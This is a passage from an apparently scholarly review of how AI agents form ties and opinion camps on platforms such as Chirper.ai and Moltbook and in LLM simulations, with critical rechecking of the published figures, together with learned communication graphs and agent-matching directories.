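Influence could explain the rise, but so could a change across the whole platform. Hashemi and Macy found that a commercial detector identified the agents' posts as AI-generated more easily over time. Agents may therefore have been drifting towards a common style whether or not they were linked. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to follow, over the same period, pairs of agents that never linked.

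The evidence on politics is harder to interpret. Hashemi and Macy used GPT-4o mini to classify political posts and found 1,678 clearly liberal agents and 310 clearly conservative ones. The table compares follows among these agents with figures from human networks.

| Measure | Chirper.ai | People |
|---|---|---|
| Ties between the two sides, relative to chance | 0.34 | 0.53 |
| Ties within a side, relative to chance | 1.23 | 1.40 |
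| Assortativity | 0.13 | 0.58 |
| Polarisation | 0.78 | 0.33–0.42 |

Hashemi and Macy conclude that the agents clustered less by group than people do but were more polarised. They measured polarisation by how far an agent's ties lean to one side. If the scale runs from 0 for an even split to 1 for ties to only one side, an agent with randomly chosen ties would score about 0.69, because 84% of these agents were liberal. Most of the agents' score of 0.78 could therefore reflect the liberal majority.

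The first and third rows also seem to conflict. If liberal and conservative agents had the same number of ties on average, chance would put 26% of ties between the two sides. A ratio of 0.34 would lower this to 9%, and assortativity would be 1 − 0.34, or 0.66. The reported 0.13 would fit if conservative agents had only about a third as many ties each as liberal agents. Chance would then put about 10% of ties between the two sides, close to the 9% observed. This explanation, inferred from the published figures, suggests that political sorting was mild. In the controlled tests by Mehdizadeh and Hilbert, assortativity by politics was at least 0.94.

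Agents also sorted only weakly by toxic language. Assortativity by whether an agent had posted anything toxic was 0.06, about half the lowest figure Hashemi and Macy cite for people.

### Separating selection from influence

*Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents*, by Fadaei, Moran and Yasseri, examines whether Chirper.ai agents are linked to others with similarly gendered language, a trait that can change from week to week. The dataset covers over 70,000 agents, and the main analysis uses about 20,000 English-language agents and 824,505 follows over a year. GPT-4o mini scored each agent's weekly posts from 0 for stereotypically masculine language to 100 for stereotypically feminine language. Agents' scores often moved back and forth, but linked agents had more similar scores than chance would produce in every week. The correlation between linked agents' scores was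 near zero in randomised networks that kept each agent's number of ties.

Fadaei and colleagues measured selection by estimating how the difference in scores between two agents with no tie affected the odds of a new follow in the next week. In the first eight weeks, each standard deviation of difference lowered the odds by 17.5%. At that rate, an agent's odds of following an account with the same score would be about 1.5 times its odds of following one two standard deviations away (1/0.825²). The preference then disappeared. In weeks 17 to 32, agents slightly favoured accounts with different scores, and near the end of the year they again favoured those with similar scores.

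Fadaei and colleagues suggest that similarity mattered less as the network became denser. But they also report that the platform replaced OpenAI's models with open-source ones around July 2023, which is when the early preference disappeared. The data cannot separate the effect of density from the effect of the new models.

Fadaei and colleagues measured influence by testing whether an agent's score moved towards the average score of the accounts it had followed the week before. A simple comparison could mislead because linked agents affect each other, so they also used accounts two steps away, which the agent's followees followed but the agent did not. They predicted the followees' average from these accounts' scores, then tested whether the prediction explained changes in the agent's score. This isolates influence if the distant accounts can affect the agent only through its followees.

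By this method, influence was statistically clear only in weeks 33 to 48. When the followees' average was one standard deviation higher, the agent's weekly change was higher by 0.07 standard deviations in the first half of that period and 0.25 in the second. The pull of an agent's own usual style was several times stronger. The method's main assumption is also doubtful on Chirper.ai, because agents can search for posts and read trending ones, and so might pick up a style directly from accounts they don't follow.

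The model behind the selection estimates controls for how many ties form overall and for the tendency to follow back, but not for shared contacts. Similar agents tend to have more contacts in common, so if triadic closure produced some of the new follows, the estimated preference for similar agents would include part of the effect of closure. The estimate therefore can't be used for *s*, the preference among strangers, in the models of closure.

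### Chirper.ai compared with human networks

*Characterizing LLM-driven Social Network* (Zhu, He and colleagues, 2025) compares the follows of 65,856 Chirper.ai agents with those of users on the largest server of Mastodon, a social network for people. The average clustering coefficient was 0.095 on Chirper.ai and 0.149 on Mastodon. The largest set of accounts that can all reach one another along the direction of follows (the largest strongly connected component) contained 76% of accounts on Chirper.ai and 26% on Mastodon.

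This suggests that Chirper.ai was less fragmented than Mastodon, but part of the difference may come from how Zhu and colleagues collected the data. They found many of the agents by tracing follows and comments from accounts they already had, so they were more likely to find well-connected agents. Their Mastodon sample started from everyone who had posted publicly on the server, including people with few ties.

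The studies appear to disagree about clustering because they use different baselines. Zhu and colleagues call it low compared with Mastodon. Hashemi and Macy found it lower than on Facebook and similar to Twitter. Fadaei and colleagues found it consistently higher than in randomised versions of the same network. All three findings can be right, but only the last comparison shows that Chirper.ai had more triangles than chance would produce given how many ties each agent had.

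The network showed little sign of separate camps. Hashemi and Macy found that the average shortest path between two agents was 3.00 steps, almost the same as the 2.95 steps in a random network whose agents had the same numbers of ties. A network divided into nearly closed groups would usually have noticeably longer paths than its random counterpart.

### High clustering and few closed triads on Moltbook

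Hou and Ji collected Moltbook's posts and comments on 2 February 2026, less than a week after the platform launched. They built a network of 17,417 agents and 161,320 ties, with each tie running from a commenter to the agent it answered. Clustering was higher than in nearly all the human networks they used for comparison. It was also higher than in versions of the Moltbook network in which they rewired the ties at random but kept each agent's number of incoming and outgoing ties.

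They also found disassortative mixing by number of ties, meaning busy agents mostly exchanged comments with quiet ones. This pattern describes a network with hubs. It does not show whether agents of the same type link to each other, as the assortativity by politics or gendered language on Chirper.ai does.

Yet Hou and Ji also report that closed triads, or triangles, were less common than in the null model. The apparent contradiction with the high clustering comes partly from how they measured each.

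Clustering was calculated on the whole network, ignoring the direction of ties, as the share of all agents' pairs of contacts that were linked. This measure gives more weight to agents with many contacts than the average over nodes used earlier. For triads, all possible sets of three agents from a random sample of 5,000 were sorted by the pattern of ties among them. Sets with no ties were more common than in the null model, and nearly every other pattern, open or closed, was rarer.

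The different definitions alone do not reconcile the results. Rewiring leaves each agent's number of ties unchanged, so the number of pairs of contacts stays almost the same. Linked pairs form closed triads and unlinked pairs form open ones, so a network with fewer closed triads than the null model should have more open ones. Both can be rarer only if the sample from the real network contained fewer ties than the samples from the rewired networks.

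Sampling could easily have had this effect, because a few agents account for a large share of the ties. In Price and colleagues' data, one agent commented on posts by 3,473 others, so it connects about six million pairs of them. Each agent had a 29% chance of entering Hou and Ji's sample, and a sample that missed a few such hubs would contain fewer triads of almost every kind. This explanation is also an inference, and counting triads in the whole network would test it. Until then, the clustering figure is the better evidence because it covers every agent.

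An excess of triangles does not prove that agents met through shared contacts. If agent A writes a post, B comments on it, and C both comments on the post and replies to B, the three form a triangle. But C may have found B's comment only because the feed showed C the post. A single busy thread can produce many such triangles.

### One-way ties and brief visits

Studies of Moltbook more consistently find low reciprocity, although the measured rate depends on the data. Price and colleagues had only comments made directly on posts, at most 100 per post. Their data left out authors' replies to commenters under the same post, so two agents counted as having a mutual tie only if each had commented on a post by the other. The 1% figure is therefore probably too low.

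Zerhoudi and colleagues had a much larger dataset of 6.7 million comments from 27 January to 9 March 2026, including many nested replies. They still found a reciprocity of only 3.3%, compared with 22–60% on human platforms. Missing replies cannot explain most of the gap, because 91.4% of authors never returned to the threads they had started.

Many accounts had little opportunity to build relationships. In the first twelve days, 46% of the active accounts that Price and colleagues observed posted or commented exactly once. The median time between an account's first and last action was two and a half minutes. Models of triadic closure assume that accounts find new ties through existing ones, which these accounts could hardly have done.

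### Groups that depend on the definition of a tie

Hou and Ji found a small number of large communities on Moltbook. Modularity was higher and community sizes were more equal than in rewired versions of the network. The higher modularity means the grouping was stronger than the agents' activity alone would produce.

Price and colleagues built two networks from the same platform, and the networks looked different. In one, they linked agents that had posted in the same submolt and kept only the strongest 10% of these ties. In the other, they linked each agent that commented on a post to the agent that wrote it.

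| | Posting in the same submolt | Commenting on a post |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | 9,999 | 14,067 |
| Communities found | 79 | 56 |
| Agents in the largest community | 7,291 | 1,791 |
| Modularity | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Ties between communities | 35% | 70% |

The network based on shared submolts looks more divided than the comment network, largely because of how it is defined. It links agents that posted in the same submolt, even if they never exchanged a message. Most agents (88%) posted in only one, so each small submolt appears as a tight group. When Price and colleagues left out submolts with more than 100 members, they found 99 communities and a modularity of 0.90. The comment network is more relevant to who communicates with whom, and most of its ties crossed community boundaries.

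Price and colleagues also set the algorithm to find smaller communities, because the default setting produced a few very large ones. The number of communities therefore depends on their choice of method as well as on the agents' behaviour.

The clearest clique in Price and colleagues' data was a group of 14 accounts that promoted the cryptocurrency Nano, several with names such as "XNO_Scout" and "XNO_Advocate_Bot". They posted in the same few submolts, and almost every pair was linked. One owner or a campaign by several owners could have produced what looks like strong homophily without any agent choosing similar partners. Price and colleagues avoid claims about who was behind the accounts.

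Moltbook's submolts did not sort agents well by interest. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 92.5% of submolts contained every topic in roughly equal proportions, and that 97.9% of agents never posted in a submolt that matched their profile. An earlier study by Lin and colleagues had concluded that Moltbook's agents formed thematic communities. The later data suggest that agents rarely use submolts to find others with the same interests, even if the submolts have themed names and descriptions.

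Moltbook's network is fragmented only if the direction of ties is taken into account. If direction is ignored, most agents belong to one connected network, and Hou and Ji found that its size closely matched that in the null model. If paths must follow the direction of comments, the network breaks into many parts, because agents rarely reply to comments on their posts. This fragmentation comes from one-way attention and can occur without groups of similar agents.

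### Confounds in observed agent networks

These networks show observed homophily, especially on Chirper.ai, but they do not show how much of it comes from choice, because the platforms also affect whom agents meet. Hashemi and Macy state that Chirper.ai added no bias to its agents' decisions. But according to Fadaei and colleagues, the platform offered an agent a small set of actions at each step, such as following a particular account, and typically drew them from recent activity. Agents could also search for posts by keyword. An agent that searched for posts about cats and followed random authors from the results would end up with similar contacts even if it had no preference for similar accounts.

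Shared models and prompts are another source of similarity. When Li and colleagues studied Chirper.ai in mid-2023, every agent ran on ChatGPT, so the agents shared much of their style before they interacted. The platform later used many models. Fadaei and colleagues name Claude 3.7 as the main one during their study, but Anthropic released that model in 2025, after the period their data covers. Without a reliable record of which agent ran on which model, researchers cannot test whether agents sorted by model family, or whether two linked agents sounded alike because they shared a model.

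Moltbook's checklist for agents can change the network directly. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that on 11 and 12 February, agents created up to 148,897 posts a day while comments fell below 10,000. After 1 March, a new checklist halved the number of daily posts. Agents mostly ignored general advice, such as staying on topic, until the platform made it an explicit step. Hou and Ji's data come from the platform's first week, so their results may reflect that week's instructions as much as any lasting tendency of the agents.

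Statistical methods can remove only some of these problems. The statisticians Cosma Shalizi and Andrew Thomas showed in 2011 that researchers generally cannot separate homophily from influence using observational data when an unrecorded trait affects both whom people link to and how they behave. For example, two agents may follow each other because both their prompts mention football. When a tournament begins, one may start posting about it a day before the other, which looks like influence even if neither read the other's posts. Fadaei and colleagues adjusted for each agent's constant traits and for events that affected all agents equally, but these adjustments don't account for a tournament that affects only football fans.

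Closure is easier to study with the existing data because Chirper.ai recorded when each follow was made. Researchers could measure how quickly same-type and cross-type wedges closed, as Kossinets and Watts did with email. They would also need a record of which accounts the platform showed each agent, to tell whether a wedge stayed open because the agent declined to follow an account or because it never saw that account.

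## Whether groups reinforce themselves once formed

The last premise of the argument for fragmentation is that linked agents make each other more alike or more loyal to their group. A group reinforces itself if its members adopt their contacts' opinions and replace contacts who disagree. Observational data can hardly establish this. Hashemi and Macy found that linked agents on Chirper.ai grew more similar, but a platform-wide drift could also explain that.

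The premise applies only to types that can change, such as opinions. Influence can make the judgements of agents in one model family more alike, but it cannot bring agents from other families into the group.

### Copying a contact or replacing it

The adaptive voter model describes what happens when agents can change both their opinions and their ties. Veider, Jäger and Tang (2026), in *How Recommendation Algorithms Shape Social Networks*, used a version with 100 agents, half of whom start with each of two opinions. The simulation repeats these steps:

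1. Pick an agent at random.
2. With probability *p*, the agent drops one of its ties and links to an agent that shares its opinion.
3. Otherwise, the agent adopts the opinion of a randomly chosen contact.

Suppose the travel company's agent trusts a hotel database and one of its contacts does not. The agent could end the disagreement by replacing the contact or by copying its opinion. But if it copies the contact, it will disagree with all the other contacts that shared its old opinion.

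A rough calculation shows why the balance between the two responses matters. Suppose an agent has *k* contacts, and only one disagrees with it. Replacing that contact removes one disagreement from the network. Copying it removes one and creates *k* − 1, a net increase of *k* − 2. Disagreements therefore become rarer if

*p* > (1 − *p*)(*k* − 2), or *p* > (*k* − 2)/(*k* − 1)

The calculated threshold is 2/3 for agents with four contacts and 8/9 for agents with ten. Above it, ties between the two opinions disappear while both still have many supporters, leaving two lasting camps. Below it, copying keeps creating new disagreements, and opinions keep changing until, by chance, every agent holds the same one. The true threshold is lower because an agent with one dissenting contact often has others. If two of an agent's four contacts disagree with it, copying one of them doesn't change the number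 of disagreements.

### Replacing contacts with friends of friends

Veider and colleagues compared two ways for an agent to replace a tie. In global rewiring, the agent links to any like-minded agent in the network. In local rewiring, it links to a like-minded contact of one of its contacts, and keeps its old tie if it finds none. Local rewiring is triadic closure with the strongest possible preference for like-minded agents, since an agent never links to a contact's contact who disagrees with it.

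They ran each setting 500 times on three kinds of network. They defined an echo chamber as a separate part of the network with at least two agents, all of the same opinion. They called a network polarised if both opinions survived and agents mostly had like-minded contacts. They counted it as more polarised when the opinions were more evenly split.

Frequent global rewiring produced two camps of almost equal size. Local rewiring produced many small echo chambers and many agents with no contacts. The final split between opinions was also more even, so polarisation was higher. The effect was strongest in networks that were highly clustered at the start, where the most common echo chambers had about eight agents, compared with about 18 or 37 in the other two kinds of network.

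Under both rules, agents ended up with like-minded contacts. Local rewiring separated agents who agreed with each other, though it did not make their contacts more similar in the end. The likely reason is that no introduction can reach an agent or group that has been cut off, as in Asikainen and colleagues' model when every new tie comes from an introduction. Veider and colleagues did not test a mixture of local and global rewiring, which might have reconnected some of the groups.

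Even with a weaker preference for like-minded agents, where one replacement connection in ten went to an agent with the opposite opinion, local rewiring left most agents isolated and produced more echo chambers than global rewiring.

### Camps among agents that can leave their partners

In the voter model, agents copy their contacts' opinions and replace contacts at fixed rates. In *Emergence of polarization in networks of large language model agents* (2026), Piao, Lu and colleagues let language models make both decisions. Most of their networks had 1,000 agents running on GPT-3.5, and other models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, gave comparable results. Their 2025 preprint, *Emergence of human-like polarization among large language model agents*, describes the experiments in detail.

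Each network discussed either party allegiance, gun control or a ban on abortion. Agents reported their opinions on a five-level scale from left to right. At the start, 40% were neutral, and ties did not depend on opinion. In each round, an agent wrote reasons for its opinion and decided whether to keep talking to a current partner. If it declined, it received a random new partner. It then wrote a message to persuade the partner, and agents updated their opinions after reading their contacts' messages.

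Most agents moved into a left-leaning or right-leaning camp, and the share of neutral agents fell to 22.5% on party allegiance, 0.4% on gun control and 5.1% on abortion. Eventually, 48.5% to 88.3% of interactions took place within a camp, depending on the issue. Agents also became more extreme when their like-minded contacts held more extreme opinions, so the camps reinforced their members' views.

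The experiment did not involve triadic closure, because agents got new partners at random. They sorted themselves only by choosing which partners to keep. This can be enough to divide a network. If two camps are equal in size and agents leave partners from the other camp three times as readily as partners from their own, three quarters of ties will end up within camps.

The agents' choice of partners affected the outcome. When Piao and colleagues ran a control experiment that replaced the agents' own network with a random or unchanging one, a single camp came to dominate. This matches the voter model, in which agents who copy their neighbors without changing their connections reach consensus.

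GPT-3.5's political bias affected the size of the camps more than whether they formed. The left-leaning camp was larger at first, partly because right-leaning agents more often wrote messages that contradicted their assigned opinion. When the researchers told agents to check their messages and opinions for consistency, two camps still formed, but they were balanced.

The researchers then tried five interventions on a network that had already polarised over 35 rounds:

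- pairing agents at random;
- letting agents hear only moderate versions of the opposing view;
- telling agents to seek out partners with diverse opinions;
- telling agents to be open to persuasion;
- adding influential agents that sent neutral messages to everyone.

All five interventions reduced polarisation significantly, but the largest reductions were only 11.8%, for openness to persuasion, and 8.8%, for neutral influencers. Moderate opposing messages changed opinions by only about 2%. Telling agents to seek out diverse partners also did little, because the network had nearly settled and the instruction brought them into contact with few such partners.

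Random ties therefore prevented two camps from forming when they were present from the start, but random pairing did little to dissolve camps that already existed. This supports Asikainen and colleagues' advice to act before a network settles. The comparison is not exact, since a longer intervention might have had a larger effect.

### Language-model agents and friend-of-friend recommendations

Gu, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested introductions more directly in *Language-Grounded Co-evolution of Opinions and Ties*. They began with a network of about 1,000 real social media users who had discussed COVID-19 vaccines, and had language models write new posts for them. From time to time, a user read recent posts by their contacts and by a list of candidates, then replaced one contact with a candidate.

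| Source of candidates | Modularity | Clustering coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Friends of friends | 0.711 | 0.056 |
| Random users | 0.689 | 0.029 |
| Users with the most similar posts | 0.745 | 0.067 |
| Users farthest away in the network | 0.679 | 0.029 |

Compared with random candidates, friends of friends nearly doubled clustering but raised modularity only slightly. Recommending users with similar posts divided the network more.

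Gu and colleagues also report that friend-of-friend recommendations increased "stance polarization" the most. They measured this as the difference between the shares of posts for and against vaccination, which is zero when the two sides are equal and largest when everyone agrees. The increase therefore shows that posts became more one-sided, but not that two opposing camps grew further apart.

More frequent rewiring reduced modularity in these simulations but splits the network in the voter model. This may be partly because the network already had strong communities and the candidates for new ties were usually random users, so new ties often crossed community boundaries. The language models' explanations for their choices also included reasons other than agreement, such as novelty, tone and the quality of information.

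The rule for choosing contacts can create groups even if agents readily change their minds. In each round, Jiang, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-based Modeling*, relinked every agent to the five others whose stated opinions were closest to its own original position. Echo chambers formed regardless of the starting network and of whether the agents used language models, numerical rules or a mixture. Populations of language-model agents were less polarised, but largely because agents gave up their original positions.

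### Fixed ties and the pull towards agreement

In most experiments where agents cannot leave their contacts, they move towards agreement. In *Physics of Agents*, El, Paeng and colleagues (2026) simulated more than 10,000 communities, typically of 32 agents that exchanged messages for eight rounds. The agents either answered mathematics questions with two possible answers or said whether they agreed with political statements. The researchers fixed the ties in advance and labelled each one friendly or unfriendly. Agents saw messages from friendly and unfriendly contacts separately.

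El and colleagues then fitted a formula for the probability that an agent would give a particular answer in the next round. It combines the agent's own leaning with the current answers of its contacts, and gives friendly and unfriendly contacts different weights. A positive weight means agents move towards a contact's answer, and a negative weight means they move away. The weights below are derived from the published coefficients.

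| Model | Friendly, maths | Unfriendly, maths | Friendly, politics | Unfriendly, politics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 3.03 | 0.18 | 3.00 | −0.47 |
| Gemma 3n | 1.25 | 0.73 | 0.99 | 0.20 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 1.91 | 0.51 | 1.76 | −0.01 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.94 | 0.36 | 2.34 | 0.32 |

In six of the eight cases, agents moved towards the answers of both friendly and unfriendly contacts, though less towards those of unfriendly ones. Only GPT-4o mini clearly moved away from unfriendly contacts' answers, and only on political statements. El and colleagues conclude that unfriendly ties are too weak to keep two camps apart. They found that more communities reached consensus as the rounds went on, though strong personal leanings could still sustain a split.

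This is consistent with the camps that Piao and colleagues found. Attraction between contacts leads to general agreement if enough ties join the two sides, but it makes each side more uniform if agents have already dropped those ties.

Evidence on repulsion is mixed. Piao and colleagues found that contact with opposing agents sometimes went together with more extreme opinions. *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?* (2026) tested this directly by giving an agent with strong opinions a hostile neighbour. On all five models, the agent either moved towards the neighbour or did not move. When two communities started with opposite opinions, the gap between them shrank to 38–55% of its original size. It hardly changed when the prompt gave agents a confirmation bias, a tendency to favour information that supports what they already believe.

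A divided network can also delay agreement without preventing it. In *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues, 2026), 20 agents with fixed ties discussed topics such as veganism and remote work for 80 rounds. They usually reached consensus, at a speed close to what a standard model predicts, in which each agent repeatedly averages its contacts' opinions.

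In that model, if two groups are equal in size and a share *T* of each agent's contacts belongs to its own group, each round of averaging multiplies the difference in opinion between the groups by 2*T* − 1. The difference halves in one round when 75% of ties are within groups, in about seven rounds at 95%, and in about 34 at 99%. Halving takes longer if agents also give weight to their own previous opinions. Two groups that rarely interact could therefore look permanently divided throughout a task, even though they would eventually agree.

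### Factual questions, political questions and model bias

El and colleagues found that correct answers to the mathematics questions attracted agents more strongly than wrong ones. Communities switched from a wrong majority to a correct one more often than the reverse. Political statements have no correct answer, and the models' own leanings had more influence on the result. Opinions drifted to the right in three of the four models, whereas Piao and colleagues' GPT-3.5 agents had drifted to the left. The two studies used different models, prompts and statements, so neither drift is a general property of language models.

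Yazici and colleagues found that the topic could matter more than the agents' starting opinions. Groups that began mostly in favour of Bitcoin could turn against it, while those that began opposed tended to stay opposed. Discussions of veganism were biased in its favour.

*Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations* (Cau, Failla and Rossetti, 2026), earlier titled *Network Effects and Agreement Drift in LLM Debates*, examined both model bias and network structure. It used networks of 100 agents with five levels of homophily, from ties only between opposing groups to a complete preference for one's own group. One group strongly agreed that a ship is still the same ship after every part has been replaced, and the other strongly disagreed. The agreeing group made up 50%, 30% or 10% of the population.

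When agents ran on Llama 3.2 3B and the groups were equal in size, low homophily led most agents to agree with the statement within about 20 rounds. Higher homophily slowed this shift, and with complete homophily, several opinions remained after 100 rounds. Under the study's rules, agents with identical opinions could not change each other's minds, so the opinion changes with complete homophily imply that at least a few ties still connected the groups.

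Agents running on Gemma 3 4B barely changed their opinions at any level of homophily. They began to shift only when the prompt also included the distribution of opinions among their contacts. Even then, a minority of 10% grew substantially only when all ties linked opposing groups. With the same information, Llama agents moved towards agreement when the minority started at 10%, unless homophily was complete. A minority could thus win over the majority if the model was biased towards the minority's opinion and enough ties linked the groups.

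These results come from one topic, with one network for each level of homophily. The rules also moved an agent's opinion away from its partner's whenever the agent rejected an argument, so the study cannot show whether the models would do this without that rule.

When agents can change their ties, the outcome can also depend on which language model they use. In a preliminary simulation by Gu and colleagues, ChatGPT agents split into opposing clusters over vaccines, while Gemini agents moved towards a shared positive view. Gemini agents often wrote neutral or supportive posts even when told to oppose vaccines. Agents that do not keep to an assigned opinion are unlikely to sustain a group based on it.

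### Agreement as a separate danger

Agents that don't split into separate camps can still converge on a wrong answer. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) reports that when most agents in a group began with a wrong answer, debate ended with every agent supporting that answer 76% of the time, for both Qwen and Llama. Without communication, all agents gave the same wrong answer in 54% of such cases for Qwen and 43% for Llama. Yet debate raised Qwen's overall accuracy from 88.0% to 89.2%. Debate can therefore improve average accuracy while making the remaining errors harder to notice, because no agent is left to dispute them.

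This is compatible with the corrections that El and colleagues observed. Groups may correct more errors than they introduce, even if most groups that start out wrong stay wrong.

*Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) showed that a whole population of agents can adopt shared conventions without central control. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) found that interaction can magnify the biases of individual models, create new ones or reverse individual preferences, depending on the size of the group. Tests of single agents or small groups might therefore not reveal the bias that a large population would adopt.

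Measures of segregation would not detect this danger, because a network can be well integrated, with no distinct communities, while all its agents share the same error. Adding ties between groups exposes each group to other opinions, but it also speeds up agreement, so it can make the problem worse. The travel company would have a reason to check a hotel's reliability if its agents had split into two camps over it, but it would have no such warning if they had all adopted the same false rating.

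## Where models of human acquaintance stop describing AI agents

Researchers built models of triadic closure to describe people, who choose their friends, meet many of them through other friends, have time for only a few, and remember them. AI agents may do none of these things. Each difference changes part of the model by Asikainen and colleagues, in which *c* is the share of candidates who come through existing contacts and *s* is the probability of accepting a candidate of one's own type. The calculations below are original and extend that model to two groups of equal size that behave alike.

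### Ties set by a designer or a scheduler

In many working systems, agents do not choose whom they communicate with. The simplest designs use a fixed graph, such as a chain, a star around one coordinator, or a complete graph in which every agent writes to every other. Newer systems learn the graph from experience.

*QueenBee* (Tian, Yao and Cui, 2026) optimises the communication graph centrally. In each round, a single program determines which agents send messages, to whom, and with what instructions. The planner, a language model, keeps rewriting this program. Other software tests each new version against the one it came from and records what worked and what failed for the planner's next attempt. The test tasks spread the necessary information across several agents. With five agents running on gpt-oss-120b, QueenBee scored 54.4%, compared with 40.8% for the best fixed pattern, in which agents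 broadcast to everyone.

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Q-Mix*, leave more to the agents. In each round, each of three agents picks one of six actions:

- work alone;
- send its message to all the others;
- query one other agent;
- collect messages from all the others;
- pass its work to the next agent for checking;
- debate with one partner.

The three choices together determine the graph for that round. Each agent chooses using a small neural network that estimates the value of every action from the task, the history and the current graph. Training rewards the whole team for accuracy and subtracts a penalty for the tokens it uses. The method combines the agents' estimates so that when each agent takes the action it values most, the team's combined action also has the highest joint estimate. The trained agents mostly broadcast on hard mathematics problems and often worked alone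 on coding problems that the model could already solve.

Even these agents choose how to communicate more than whom to communicate with. *Learning Who Talks to Whom* (Li, Yu et al., 2026) points out that predefined rules turn the agents' actions into links without explicitly considering their roles. The paper's own system, ACTS, comes closer to partner choice. It scores how relevant each agent is to each other agent, based on their roles and progress, and its selective actions keep only partners with above-average scores. With gpt-oss-120b, ACTS averaged 75.0% accuracy over nine benchmarks, compared with 71.8% for Agent Q-Mix. When fixed partners replaced the learned ones, accuracy fell to 72.5% and token use rose by more than a third.

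Dochkina (2026), in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, used more than 20,000 task runs to study how much freedom groups of agents should have. The table shows results for groups of eight agents running on GPT-4.1 mini. A language model scored the quality of their work from 0.25 to 1.

| How the group organised itself | Quality |
|---|---|
| A coordinator assigned the roles | 0.640 |
| Agents worked in a fixed order, each choosing its role after reading all earlier work | 0.724 |
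| Agents announced their intentions, then decided | 0.510 |
| Agents decided all at once, with only a record of past roles | 0.503 |

The fixed order also beat the coordinator by 12–14% in groups of 16 agents on three stronger models. But the agents could not choose their partners. Under the fixed order, each agent reads the work of everyone before it, so every pair has a tie. If the 16 agents were split evenly between two types, 64 of the 120 ties would join agents of different types, whatever the agents preferred.

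When someone else sets the ties between agents, the graph depends on that person's rule rather than on the agents' own *s*. This makes fragmentation less likely inside a team that has to produce one answer. The rule can still sort agents, most obviously when a company builds each team from a single provider's models.

If agents from the same model family could communicate in fewer tokens, a scheduler trained with a penalty on tokens could also learn to favour ties between them. The tests of QueenBee, Agent Q-Mix and ACTS could not reveal this, because all the agents in a team ran on the same model.

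Agents have more choice on open networks. In the AI Village, a project where language-model agents pursue open-ended goals, the organisers told the agents to interact with AI agents outside the project. AI Digest's *Interact with other AI agents outside the Village!* reports that the agents built an "embassy" for outside contact and had live conversations with more than 15 external agents.

### Partners found through a directory

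An agent that finds its partners in a directory doesn't need introductions. A draft submitted to the IETF, a body that sets internet standards, defines a registry of agents that a client can search. The registry may be central or spread over several operators. The draft's next version adds matching by meaning, so an agent can describe a task and receive a list of candidates.

The open-source project abi-core, for example, ranks agents by the cosine similarity between a query and each agent's description, according to its documentation. Hashemi and Macy used the same measure to compare agents' posts.

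If agents find all their candidates through search, *c* is zero, so introductions cannot amplify the sorting. But the model assumes that candidates are a random sample of the population, and the top results of a search are not.

Let *m* be the share of an agent's suggested candidates that belong to its own type. The same-type share of its ties, *T*, then satisfies

*T*/(1 − *T*) = [*m*/(1 − *m*)] × [*s*/(1 − *s*)]

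The bias in the search therefore multiplies the agent's own preference. If a search returns four similar candidates for every different one, an agent with no preference will have partners in the same ratio. If the agent also accepts its own type three times as readily, the ratio will be 12 to one, and *T* will be 0.92.

A small difference between descriptions is enough to produce such a search. Suppose a directory ranks agents by how closely their profiles resemble the searcher's own. The similarity scores follow a bell curve, and agents from the searcher's model family score half a standard deviation higher on average. That family will then make up 71% of the top tenth of results and 80% of the top hundredth.

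Matching on similar descriptions leaves *s* unchanged but makes it look higher. A researcher who saw 80% same-type ties and assumed random candidates would conclude that agents preferred their own type by four to one, when they might have no preference. The sorting does not reinforce itself, because the results depend on the descriptions and not on existing ties. It would reinforce itself if directories started to list an agent's past partners, or if linked agents began to describe themselves alike.

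A search for a needed skill can affect the network very differently from a search for similar profiles, even when both use the same software. When the travel company's agent needs help with visas, it searches for a description of the visa expertise it lacks. Agents from any family can match that description, so *m* may stay close to the make-up of the population.

### An experiment with 239 personal agents

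*We Gave a Village Personal AI Agents. Here's What Happened* (Kosters, Law and Vendrov, 2026) describes a large field test of central matching, held in June 2026 at Edge Esmeralda, a month-long temporary community in Northern California. The organisers offered participants personal AI agents, and by the end there were 239, each with its own memory.

Participants told their agents what they were looking for, such as a cofounder, advice or a buyer for a spare bottle of milk. A company called Index Network searched for possible matches, and the agents then negotiated for their owners. An agent could ask a question, request evidence, suggest a better reason to meet, accept or refuse. People received a suggestion only if both agents found a reason to continue.

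| Stage | Number | Compared with the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Requests from participants | 505 | |
| Possible matches | 9,688 | about 19 per request |
| Suggestions shown to people | 572 | 5.9% |
| Suggestions accepted | 147 | 25.7% |

The software and the agents removed 94% of the possible matches before anyone saw them, so they had far more influence than the participants over who could meet. Of the 11,593 negotiation sessions, 82% ended within two exchanges. About twenty residents wrote their own negotiating rules for their agents.

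The accepted matches linked people, not agents, so the experiment shows that central matching can replace introductions but does not show which agents other agents prefer.

Index Network classified 67% of the connections people sought as crossing backgrounds or social clusters. This is weak evidence of mixing because it describes the connections people wanted, not the ones they made. It also lacks a baseline. Random matching would have crossed clusters 67% of the time in a community of three equal clusters, and 80% of the time in one of five equal clusters.

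Comparing the share of same-cluster pairs at each stage would give better evidence. If the share rose between the 9,688 possible matches and the 572 suggestions, that would show that the software and the agents were sorting. A further rise among the 147 accepted suggestions would show that people were sorting too.

According to Index Network's *@indexnetwork/protocol*, the software searches with "hypothetical documents", which are examples a language model first writes of what a good result might look like. For someone who needs a designer, the example could describe a designer rather than another person who needs one, so the software need not look for similar people.

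Before the event, Edge Esmeralda (2026) predicted that people with active agents would make more weak ties than people with dormant ones, especially if they did not already belong to a dense group. The organisers' July report does not make this comparison, so the prediction remains untested.

Contacts still passed some information along. One participant wanted to organise a trip to the coast, and their agent mentioned it to other agents in one-to-one chats. Someone heard about the plan from their own agent and set up the group. On an open network, agents might also rely on introductions because a trusted partner's recommendation is easier to check than a stranger's description of itself. Directories lower *c*, but nobody has measured by how much.

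### Cheap ties and limited attention

In the model of Asikainen and colleagues, an agent drops an old tie whenever it adds a new one. This assumption fits people, who have limited time for friends. An AI agent needs almost no resources to store a partner's address, and if it never drops a partner, it may run out of similar ones to add.

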